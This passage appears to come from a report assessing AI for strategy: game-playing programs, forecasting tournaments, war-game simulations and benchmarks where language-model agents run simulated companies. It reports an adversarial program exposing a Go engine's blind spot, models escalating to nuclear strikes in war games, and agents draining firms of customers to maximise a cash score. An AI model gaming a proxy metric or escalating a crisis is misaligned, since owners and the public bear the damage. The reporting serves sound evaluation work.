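The rule is short, readable code. Google DeepMind lists this as an advantage, because engineers can predict what the code will do and fix it if it goes wrong. AlphaEvolve wrote the rule, but ordinary software now applies it, so AlphaEvolve doesn't run the data centres itself.

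AlphaEvolve has also helped the logistics company FM Logistic improve its warehouse routing by 10.4% over the previous best solution, according to *DeepMind's AlphaEvolve strikes again*, a post that quotes Google Cloud. The post gives a saving of more than 15,000 kilometres of warehouse travel a year "at full operational scale", which sounds like a projection. Because the baseline is the previous best solution, the 10.4% does not measure how far AlphaEvolve outperforms a human planner.

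Another Google system uses learned AI to forecast how long a customer will keep a rented virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* gives an example in which the expected lifetime is 0.2 days at the start. If the virtual machine is still running after a day, the forecast is another 4 days, and after a week it is another 10. The forecasts rise because most virtual machines stop quickly, so one that has lasted a week is probably there for a long job. A conventional scoring rule then uses the forecasts to group virtual machines that should finish at about the same time, which leaves more physical computers empty for new work.

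### Amazon's staffing test

Amazon has tested software for deciding where each warehouse worker should be, a problem that looks just as well-defined. The system can reassign workers every three minutes and is meant to save up to 7 million working hours a year, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Some managers asked engineers to switch it off, according to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account of a July 2026 Business Insider report on internal documents and messages about the test.

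They had several complaints:

- It moved people away after a brief drop in parcels, even though the volume could recover within minutes.
- It took workers from critical areas and left others with nothing to do while its different parts synchronised.
- Some parcels travelled round the warehouse several times before anyone processed them properly.
- It treated workers as interchangeable. One manager asked if it understood that a man of 1.90 metres and 113 kilograms was better at chasing parcels than a 67-year-old woman who weighed less than 45.

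If the managers are right, the system was solving the wrong problem. Suppose it takes four minutes to walk to another area. Moving a worker there and back wastes eight minutes, so it isn't worth doing for a five-minute lull. A solver can easily account for this, but only if its designers include walking time. The complaint about differences between workers applies equally to the relief agency's "nurse-day", which treats all nurses as the same.

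Amazon's internal documents put more of the blame on managers. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, quotes one as saying that manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best models unless the system enforced its decisions. Another argued that Amazon could not really measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. The documents also said that some warehouses kept more staff than needed and hid hours by editing time records. One planning document set enforcement as the final goal for 2026.

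Amazon told Business Insider that the report's main premise was wrong. It said it was testing the technology in a small number of American warehouses, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software only gave them better information. It described the complaints as isolated observations from early in the pilot that did not reflect how the system works now. It called its savings figures theoretical estimates.

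Amazon has a point that if managers override a third of the recommendations, nobody can tell whether the software or the managers did better, because the warehouse's output reflects both. But enforcing the software everywhere wouldn't show which is better either, because there would be nothing to compare it with. A fairer test would let the software decide in some weeks and the managers in others, then compare parcels shipped, hours worked and injuries. The managers' complaints show that the system has made mistakes, but it would take a published comparison like this to show whether managers make fewer.

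### Learning by self-play

Games have fixed rules but, unlike warehouse planning, they involve rivals who try to defeat the plan. In *self-play*, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. It starts with random moves and improves by reinforcement learning, with winning as the reward. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so the two are always evenly matched.

Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) are the classic successes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours, it reached a superhuman level in all three and convincingly beat a world-champion program in each.

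One of the newest results comes from Generals.io, an online game that is closer to war. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play the two-player version in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Each player has a base on a grid, sees only the cells near their own territory, and wins by capturing the other's base. Players also have to allocate resources. Capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 army units. The castle then produces one unit every two turns, so the player needs 80 to 100 turns to recover the units. During that time, the player has a smaller army and is easier to attack.

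The program gained one point for a win, lost one for a defeat, and got no other guidance. A player making random moves, as the program did early on, almost never finds the enemy base, so the researchers began with the bases only two to six cells apart and moved them further away as the program improved. Training took seven days on four chips. The program then played people on the game's public site for two months.

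| Opponent | Program's wins | Program's losses | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human players | 877 | 192 | 82% |
| Human players rated 100 or more | 110 | 48 | 70% |
| Mithraaaa, by reputation the best player ever | 189 | 67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu, another top player | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Human.exe, an earlier program with hand-written rules | 13 | 0 | 100% |

(The records against the two named players include a few later games.)

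The program came first in all ten weekly rankings, so Straka and colleagues have good grounds for calling it superhuman. But people won 18% of their games against it. Speed may be part of its advantage, because the game allows two moves a second and people get tired.

It won all 13 games against Human.exe, which qualifies the claim that conventional optimisation deserves most of the credit. Human.exe uses standard optimisation methods to gather armies and choose moves, including one for the same kind of problem as fitting projects into a budget. Solvers do very well when nobody reacts to the plan, but this result suggests that self-play can do much better against a rival who hides and reacts.

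### Bluffing and bargaining

Hidden information changes which plans are good, because an opponent can easily defeat a predictable one. Suppose the relief agency can send a convoy by a north road, delivering 10 tonnes of food, or by a south road, delivering 6. An armed group can ambush one of the roads, and an ambushed convoy delivers nothing. If the agency always takes the north road, the group will learn to wait there.

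The agency does best to choose at random. If it goes north with probability *p*, it delivers an average of 10*p* tonnes when the group waits in the south and 6(1 − *p*) when the group waits in the north. When *p* is 3/8, the average is 3.75 tonnes wherever the group waits, and no policy guarantees a higher average against a group that has worked out how the agency chooses. So the agency should use the better road less than half the time.

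This guarantee is much like a solver's bound, and programs for two-player games with hidden information are built to approach it. Poker was an early success. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) dates a winning strategy for Texas hold 'em to 2015. In 2019, Meta researchers introduced Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker.

Stratego, a board game in which players arrange their pieces in secret, took longer. A game often takes hundreds of moves, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible game states at 10⁵³⁵. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*, DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against human experts in 2022 and reached third place on an online gaming site. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and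 Test-Time Search* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues judged that earlier efforts, some with budgets in the millions of dollars, had not reached the level of the top human players. They report that their own system achieved "vastly superhuman" play for a few thousand dollars.

The guarantee holds only when there are two sides and one side's gain is always the other's loss. Many strategic decisions aren't like this. The relief agency and the armed group might both prefer a deal in which the convoys pass safely and the group's own villages get food. Self-play can fail in such cases because copies of one program may settle on habits that people don't share. Koster and colleagues had a similar problem when their payout rule suited model players but not real ones.

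Diplomacy is the best-known test of bargaining. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises they are free to break, and then all move at once. Gizmodo's *DeepMind's New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in 'Stratego'* lists it among the games at which AI had beaten people by 2022. That result came from Meta's Cicero, which sent messages to human players and planned its moves around what they were likely to do. It had learned from records of human games as well as from self-play. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. This was a strong result, but it does not mean Cicero beat every player, and its opponents were not all experts. Straka and colleagues leave the team and many-player versions of Generals.io to future work.

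### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Self-play teaches a program to handle the positions it meets in practice, but it may never meet some that a person could set up on purpose. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional. He slowly built a large loop of stones around one of KataGo's groups and distracted it with moves elsewhere on the board. KataGo didn't respond to the danger, which a human player would probably have noticed, until it was too late.

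Pelrine learned the trick by studying how another program beat KataGo. Researchers had trained that program to search for KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo therefore lost to a person who had learned from an AI, which is the hardest kind of comparator to beat. His win also shows that a program can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit repeatedly.

Straka and colleagues describe a related problem with an earlier Generals.io program. When its developers rewarded it only for winning, self-play produced an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. The developers solved this by also rewarding intermediate progress. The newer program didn't need those extra rewards, perhaps because it trained for much longer.

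The danger is greater outside games, where an armed group that finds a weakness in the relief agency's planning software could rob every convoy until somebody notices.

### Known rules, cheap trials and a clear score

AlphaEvolve and the game-playing programs depend on three things that the choice of whether to enter a region mostly lacks.

| | Generals.io | Google's job scheduling | Entering a region |
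|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Every legal move is on a list | Engineers know what each machine can hold | The armed group may do something that nobody has considered |
| Cheap trials | A simulator can run millions of turns a second | A program can score a new rule automatically | One three-year lease |
| Clear score | Win or lose | Share of resources in use | Disputed, and not known for two years |

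Clear scores are especially important for AlphaEvolve because its evaluator scores each proposal automatically. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Nobody could write a similar evaluator for a relief agency's ten-year plan without first deciding what the agency should value and making assumptions about how the next ten years would go.

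The lack of trials is hard to overcome. If a strategist makes the right choice 55% of the time, that record begins to stand out clearly from 50% chance only after about 400 decisions. The Generals.io program could play that many games in a couple of days. A company that makes one major acquisition every two years would need 800 years, during which its markets, rivals and products would all change.

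Today's programs can handle some decisions that involve rivals and delayed results. In the strategy game Generals.io, players face opponents, hidden information and investments that take time to produce results. The program handles these well because the rules never change and it can practise without limit.

Many strategic decisions also contain smaller problems with fixed rules. Once an agency has decided to enter a region, a solver can plan its warehouses and truck routes better than a logistics officer can. It can also find the best plan for each of several possible futures, so the board can see what it would give up by signing a lease if a road later closed.

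The agency could test the decision itself repeatedly by building a simulation of the region and having a program play through the three-year lease a million times. The program would probably become very good at outmaneuvering the simulated armed group. Whether it could outmaneuver the real group would depend on how closely the simulation matched reality.

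## Predicting what a decision will lead to

The relief agency needs a forecast to decide, and a simulation of the region is one kind. Suppose its three-year lease would let it help 9,000 people if the main road stays open, and nobody if the road closes. The same money would help 3,000 people elsewhere. The agency should sign only if the road has more than a one-in-three chance of staying open, since a third of 9,000 is 3,000.

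The board only needs to know whether the probability is high enough to justify signing. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 90%, it should sign either way. But if one says 30% and the other says 40%, and only the higher figure would justify signing, the board has to work out which forecaster to believe.

### Chance, chaos and rivals

Some uncertainty comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. Forecasting contests often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the road has a 30% chance of staying open, a forecaster who says 30% will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 40% will score 0.22. The perfect forecast scores only 0.01 better, but the agency would sign the lease if given one forecast and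 refuse it if given the other.

Whether an event counts as chance depends on what the forecaster can find out. If the armed group's commander has already decided to close the road, a good informant could reduce the 30% to nearly zero.

Chaos is a different problem. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially even if everything follows an exact rule. Suppose locusts threaten the region's crops, and *x* is their number as a share of the most the land could feed. In a textbook model of this kind, next season's share is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The true share is 0.300, but a surveyor measures 0.301:

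| Season | True share | Forecast from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

By the tenth season, the agency expects a plague and gets almost no locusts. The error roughly doubles each season, so a survey 1,000 times as precise would keep the forecast useful for only about ten more seasons. More computing wouldn't help, because the arithmetic is already easy. Real weather behaves similarly. Forecasts become random about 15 days out, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

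When someone acts on a forecast, rivals can respond in ways that make it wrong. For example, if a forecaster calls a road safe and every convoy then takes it, rivals may start attacking that road.

### Whether extra intelligence stops paying

Monica Anderson (2010) and Neil Lawrence (2016) argue that a much more intelligent planner would gain little, according to Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* One reason is that possibilities multiply with each step of a plan, like the agency's combinations of projects, so looking twice as far ahead takes far more than twice the work. The other is that noise builds up over time, as in the locust forecast. Sotala thinks this probably applies to predicting human societies too.

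He replies that prediction can have a limit without people being anywhere near it. He concludes that the limits are real but AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

People's forecasting records support him up to a point. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues on *superforecasters*, the people with the best records. They could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. So skill can let people forecast much further ahead, and most people are well short of the limit, though superforecasters might be close to it.

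Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Kapoor and Narayanan think most of the remaining error is unavoidable.

In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied similar reasoning to strategy. They argued that AI's advantage lies in short-term tasks with clear feedback. Over long periods, they said, the world is so unpredictable that extra processing power gives little edge, and people can use short-term AI tools themselves. Their argument holds even if people are bad at long-term strategy, as long as machines aren't much better. There was little evidence either way at the time, but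 there is now some from business and from public forecasting contests.

### Thirty crowdfunding campaigns

Kickstarter is a website where people pay towards products that usually aren't on sale yet. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde used it to test whether language models could pick winners better than people with business experience. They chose 30 live technology campaigns, taking those closest to their deadlines. Each was based in the United States, had a goal of at least $10,000, and had launched after every model's training data ended, so no model could have learned the results in training.

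GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each campaign, leaving out the product's name, the website's name and the money raised so far. The researchers collected every prediction between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and uploaded them to a public archive before the results came in. The paper lists three campaigns as closing during those three days, but they would have been hard to look up without the names.

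Nineteen models judged every pair of campaigns twice, once in each order, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 choices per model. A campaign's rank depended on how many of its 58 comparisons it won. There were two groups of human forecasters:

- 346 managers with experience of evaluating business options shared the same 870 comparisons, making three per session. The researchers had excluded another 22 people for signs of using AI or failing attention checks.
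- Three investors, all current or recent MBA students, each put the 30 campaigns in order on paper. They worked on camera, without AI or search engines.

The main measure was the correlation between the predicted ranking and the actual ranking by money raised. A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average.

| | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
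| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Below 50% |

(The last column divides the money raised by a forecaster's five favourites by the money raised by the five most successful campaigns.)

Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because *p* = 0.063 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Gemini also had the highest score of 19 models, and the highest score in a large group is probably partly luck. The models' average correlation was 0.51, so a typical model did about as well as the best investor.

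Two of the paper's summary figures don't match its results. According to its introduction and discussion, the best human ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly, but the figure in the results is 67%, which fits a correlation of 0.45 much better. The discussion also gives the best human's share of the top five's money as 50%, which leaves out the managers, who captured 85%.

The managers scored 85% despite their poor correlation mostly because of two campaigns. A ring for controlling a computer raised $481,926 and a modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684, together 78% of the top five's total. Anyone with both among their five favourites scored at least 78%, and anyone who missed one could score at most 66%. Two products are too few to show who can reliably spot big winners, which is what an investor who cares only about those winners would want to know.

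The contest gave everyone the same information, but it was not entirely fair. Each model's ranking came from 870 separate choices, which averages out some noise, while each investor sorted the pile once. The summaries also left out pictures, which may matter to someone judging whether people will want a vacuum cleaner. A second round with 26 other campaigns gave broadly similar results for the models, with somewhat lower correlations, but no people took part, so the comparison with humans rests on one set of 30 campaigns.

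Combining people with AI didn't help. Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Merging Gemini's with that of GPT-5 Mini, another strong model, gave 0.77, but the gain is too small to distinguish from luck. Averaging works well when forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes, but a much weaker forecaster mostly adds errors. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check makes a good machine's decisions worse. But they only merged finished rankings, and didn't test letting investors question the model or tell it something the summary left out.

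### Forecasting tournaments

Public tournaments cover a wider range of events, such as elections, wars and oil prices, and test AI systems against better human forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI systems could outperform its Pro Forecasters, a selected group with strong records, by mid-2027.

By spring 2026, AI bots were nearly level with professional human forecasters. Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals, whom it calls Pros, with a team of leading bots on 99 questions about events between January and May 2026. On a scale where zero means a tie and negative numbers mean the Pros won, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. When forecasters were ranked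 individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. People took the first two places in the spring of 2026, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

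One cup is weak evidence about who forecasts best. A season has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, so luck matters a lot, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. But bots have done well in several contests with different questions and opponents, which is harder to explain by luck.

The strongest claim of parity comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41, so the difference between its accuracy and theirs was not statistically significant. A small or noisy test can miss a real difference, so this result doesn't prove that they are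 equally accurate.

The human data in this comparison is also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to object, but the institute lists the same problem as a caveat and plans to collect new human predictions this autumn.

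Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) points out that forecasters receive the market's price along with the question. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench beat that price, including the superforecasters and Cassi's system. A forecaster could do well on these questions by copying the price, so near-equal scores on them are weaker evidence about skill than they seem.

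All these contests at least use questions about the future. Researchers can also test a model on past events, but information about the result can leak into the model's research. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several claims of superhuman accuracy. In one case it describes, a model's Brier score was 0.0999, worse than a human crowd's 0.0952, until the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities and its score improved to 0.0934.

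These results count against part of Barak and Edelman's argument. Predicting an election months ahead isn't a short task with quick feedback, yet bots went from well behind the Pros to about level with them in a year. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction has held so far, because the bots haven't clearly beaten the best people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next year or two should show whether AI levels off at the human limit or passes it.

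It is less clear how well AI can forecast as far ahead as strategy often requires. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup reach four months ahead, while the agency's lease lasts three years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a possible shortcut, which is to remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and ask it to forecast those events.

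AI could change how organisations make decisions even if its forecasts are no more accurate than people's. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. At that price and speed, the relief agency could ask about 50 possible regions instead of one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says that speed also makes up for weaker judgment. One Preseen bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question.

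### When rivals react

Kickstarter campaigns couldn't respond to the models' rankings, and an election doesn't usually depend on what a bot predicts about it. But prediction markets react when people trade on forecasts. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on one such market, Kalshi. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat it, because he had already used his AI to make the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for what was left. An organisation that gains an edge from better forecasts may likewise lose it once its rivals buy the same software.

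Rivalry between states is more dangerous. In the book chapter *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, imagines countries taking strategic guidance mostly from AI. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategy scenarios, had them react to one another's moves, and then discussed the lessons with them. The trials suggested that such a contest could involve dozens of moves a day, and that the models could be drawn into a spiral towards conflict even when they were aware of the risk of escalation. He worries that events would move too fast for people and leave them as helpless observers. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he tried only a few models and scenarios.

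Larger simulations have also found escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight AI agents run imaginary countries. The same model controlled all eight in each simulation, choosing from a fixed list of actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

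Those models are now old, but newer ones weren't obviously less prone to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. In nearly all of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

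GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is a good reason not to treat these results as predictions of what an AI would do in a real crisis. If adding a deadline can make a cautious model aggressive, the results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the game. Including nuclear strikes in the list of actions may also make a model more likely to use them. A model may well recognise from the text it receives that it is in a simulation, where nobody dies. Most of these games also leave out the advisers, allies and private channels to the other side that real leaders have.

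The same objections apply to simulations in which AI behaves well. A model that acts with restraint in a test might act aggressively when a real adversary feeds it false reports.

Human players also escalate in war games, so models should be compared with people facing the same scenario. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that the players it simulated were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices. A planner using such a model to predict an opponent might therefore miss how the opponent's choices depend on who is in charge.

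### Ranking options, inventing them and causing the outcome

The Kickstarter test measured how well models rank options. People had already thought of the ring and the vacuum cleaner, built prototypes and written the sales pages. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* acknowledges this and limits its conclusion to evaluating options. It also presents the sceptics' argument that good strategy starts with a new theory of what might work, for which no data exists yet.

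The relief agency could rank the three regions on its list perfectly and still miss the best option, which might be to pay local shopkeepers to distribute the food. Forecasting contests don't test the ability to come up with options, because the organisers write the questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that no benchmark measures the upstream work of forecasting. AI might still be good at inventing options. A model could list a hundred ideas for feeding the region in a minute, and a good ranker could pick out the few worth trying, but these contests can't show whether the best idea would be on the list.

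Predicting an outcome is also different from knowing what would cause it. Suppose the road is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The agency usually enters when the road is safe (80% of the time) and seldom when it is dangerous (20%). The chance of avoiding a famine is:

| | Agency enters | Agency stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe road | 80% | 70% |
| Dangerous road | 30% | 20% |

Entering raises the chance of avoiding a famine by 10 percentage points on either kind of road. Someone who doesn't know the state of the road might ask how likely the region is to avoid a famine if the agency enters. The agency's entry is evidence that the road is safe, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. If the agency stays out, the correct forecast is 30%. Anyone who treats the 40-point difference between these forecasts as the effect of entering will get four times the true effect.

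FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* claims that its method avoids this error when one person decides, the forecaster has the full context, and the decision will be made soon and is hard to undo. The second condition matters a lot because a forecaster who already knows the state of the road learns nothing more about it from the agency's choice. FutureSearch, which sells the method, says it has validated it.

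*The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that in a test about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI systems still trail top superforecasters. The institute is studying the problem in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires, where researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. Real decisions, such as the agency's lease, can't be replayed this way.

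The result of a decision can also depend on how well people carry it out. A campaign's backers decided how much money it raised, but the success of a merger depends partly on whether the two companies' managers can work together. A model might rank mergers correctly for an average buyer but incorrectly for a buyer that handles mergers badly.

### How poor calibration shows

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. Suppose an AI gives the roads a 40% chance of staying open for every lease the agency considers, but they stay open only 25% of the time. The agency will sign every lease, because 40% is above the one-in-three chance at which a lease helps as many people as spending the money elsewhere. On average, each lease will help 9,000 × 0.25 = 2,250 people, 750 fewer than the money would have helped elsewhere.

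The agency would need about 40 leases to begin to distinguish the gap between 40% and 25% from luck, and it may sign only five in its history. It could instead test the AI on many smaller questions, such as whether a checkpoint will be open next Friday. That would reveal some kinds of overconfidence quickly, but a forecaster who is good at predicting events a week ahead can still be bad at predicting them a year ahead.

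In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast quantities in simulated Freeciv worlds, such as an empire's treasury. Each model gave a range of values, including one that it gave the outcome a 90% chance of staying below. More capable models tended to make better forecasts at the shortest horizon, where the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67, but worse ones at the longest, where it was −0.42.

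The high values caused most of the problem. Stronger models were better at spotting fast growth and extended it further, so they missed by more when it stopped. The researchers checked this with simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut them short. The correlation was −0.62, meaning that stronger models tended to forecast worse. It was +0.61 when steady growth ended in the same kind of drop, so sudden drops alone don't explain the problem. The same reversal appeared in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, where stronger models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse at 16 to 20 weeks.

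Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. It reversed the effect for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. Given figures from Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. Suppose two AIs both give a 40% chance that a cholera outbreak will pass 1,000 cases, and it ends at 400. Both get a Brier score of 0.16. But the first AI was 90% sure there would be fewer than 2,000 cases, while the second was 90% sure only that there would be fewer than 200,000. An agency that stocks enough medicine for the high estimate would buy 100 times as much if it used the second AI's forecast. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in Freeciv, where more capable models did better on yes-or-no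 questions about the same worlds. They recommend scoring the whole range of a forecast as well. ForecastBench currently asks only yes-or-no questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute plans to add questions about ranges this autumn.

The agency couldn't fix the problem by lowering every forecast of fast growth. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This may be because their usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before, works badly for AI. The post lists among their failures a forecast from this summer that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, before the end of the year. Some experts see no special problem, since even good forecasters get some questions wrong and errors about AI tend to be correlated.

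## Managing an organisation over months and years

If the relief agency signs its lease, it has to run the region for three years. Every week it will hire people, repair trucks and choose which villages to serve, and each decision affects what it can afford later. Small differences in reliability matter a lot over that time. A manager with a 1% chance each week of making a mistake that ruins the agency has about a 21% chance of lasting three years, while a manager with a 0.1% chance each week has about an 86% chance. The two would look almost identical in a one-month trial.

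Forecasting contests, such as those for ranking Kickstarter campaigns, don't test this kind of reliability, because a bad answer to one question doesn't make the next one harder. Researchers have therefore built simulated organisations for *LLM agents* to run. These are large language models that act through tools over many steps, for example by querying a database, changing a price and then checking what sold.

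*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a start-up that sells software subscriptions. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) made them finance chief of a consumer lender, and *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had them run a shop that rents out camping and picnic equipment. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to move money between a company's business units, and *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) put agents in charge of football clubs.

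| Organisation | Length | Models and runs | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 500 days | 16 models, 3 runs each | A fixed rule | In their best runs, 3 models finished with more money than they started with, and none matched the rule |
| Consumer lender | 132 months | 11 models, mostly 5 runs each | 2 finance professionals | 16% of the models' runs survived, and both professionals survived |
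| Rental shop | 200 days | 7 models, 2 runs each | A fixed rule | 1 model beat the rule in both runs, 2 beat it in one, and 4 never did |
| Company with several units | 13 scenarios | 5 models, 1 run each | Ranges of acceptable plans | 60 of 65 plans obeyed the limits, but 21 were too timid |
| Football club | One season in the main test | 4 models, 32 seasons in each role | A fixed rule | As full managers, 3 models clearly beat the rule and 1 roughly matched it |

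Researchers call these short lists of fixed rules *rule-based baselines*. Paying for a flexible agent is hard to justify if it performs worse than such a baseline.

### Running a software company

The company in CEO-Bench starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds development, rents computing capacity and negotiates with business customers. It can write its own programs to analyse the company's records. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise, the score is the cash in the bank after 500 days.

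Each simulated customer has a hidden budget and a minimum standard of quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product meets their standard and reconsider when their next bill comes due. Rivals keep raising what customers expect, partly by copying the agent's improvements.

These rules make it dangerous to save money at the wrong time:

1. Cash falls at first, because the company pays for advertising and development before customers pay for subscriptions.
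2. The agent cuts development to protect its cash.
3. A rival releases a better product, so customers expect more.
4. On their next billing date, customers who are no longer satisfied cancel.
5. The cancellations damage the company's reputation, so each dollar of advertising brings in fewer new customers. Revenue falls, and the agent has another reason to cut.

Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and its best run ended with about $71,000. Claude Fable 5 had the best run of any model, in which it let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 and finished with $12.6 million. Comparing their bank balances after a month could therefore have led someone to choose the wrong approach.

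Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol's best result is a poor guide to what an owner should expect, because it made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Counting the bankruptcies as zero, it averaged about $3.8 million, nearly four times the starting money. An investor with shares in 100 such companies might be happy with that average, but an owner with only one would probably lose everything.

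The score also leaves out the condition of the company at the end. It uses cash as a proxy for a successful company, and two agents scored well while running the company down. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers from about day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8, which finished with $2.4 million, lost all of its customers around the middle of the simulation. Both stopped investing and collected what money they could. That is sensible if the simulation ends on day 500 and only cash counts, but a real owner would also want a business worth keeping.

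When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the models, every model they tested still finished with less than it started with, so length was not the only difficulty. Removing the competitor helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lot, so reacting to a rival seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

### Whether the winning rule had inside information

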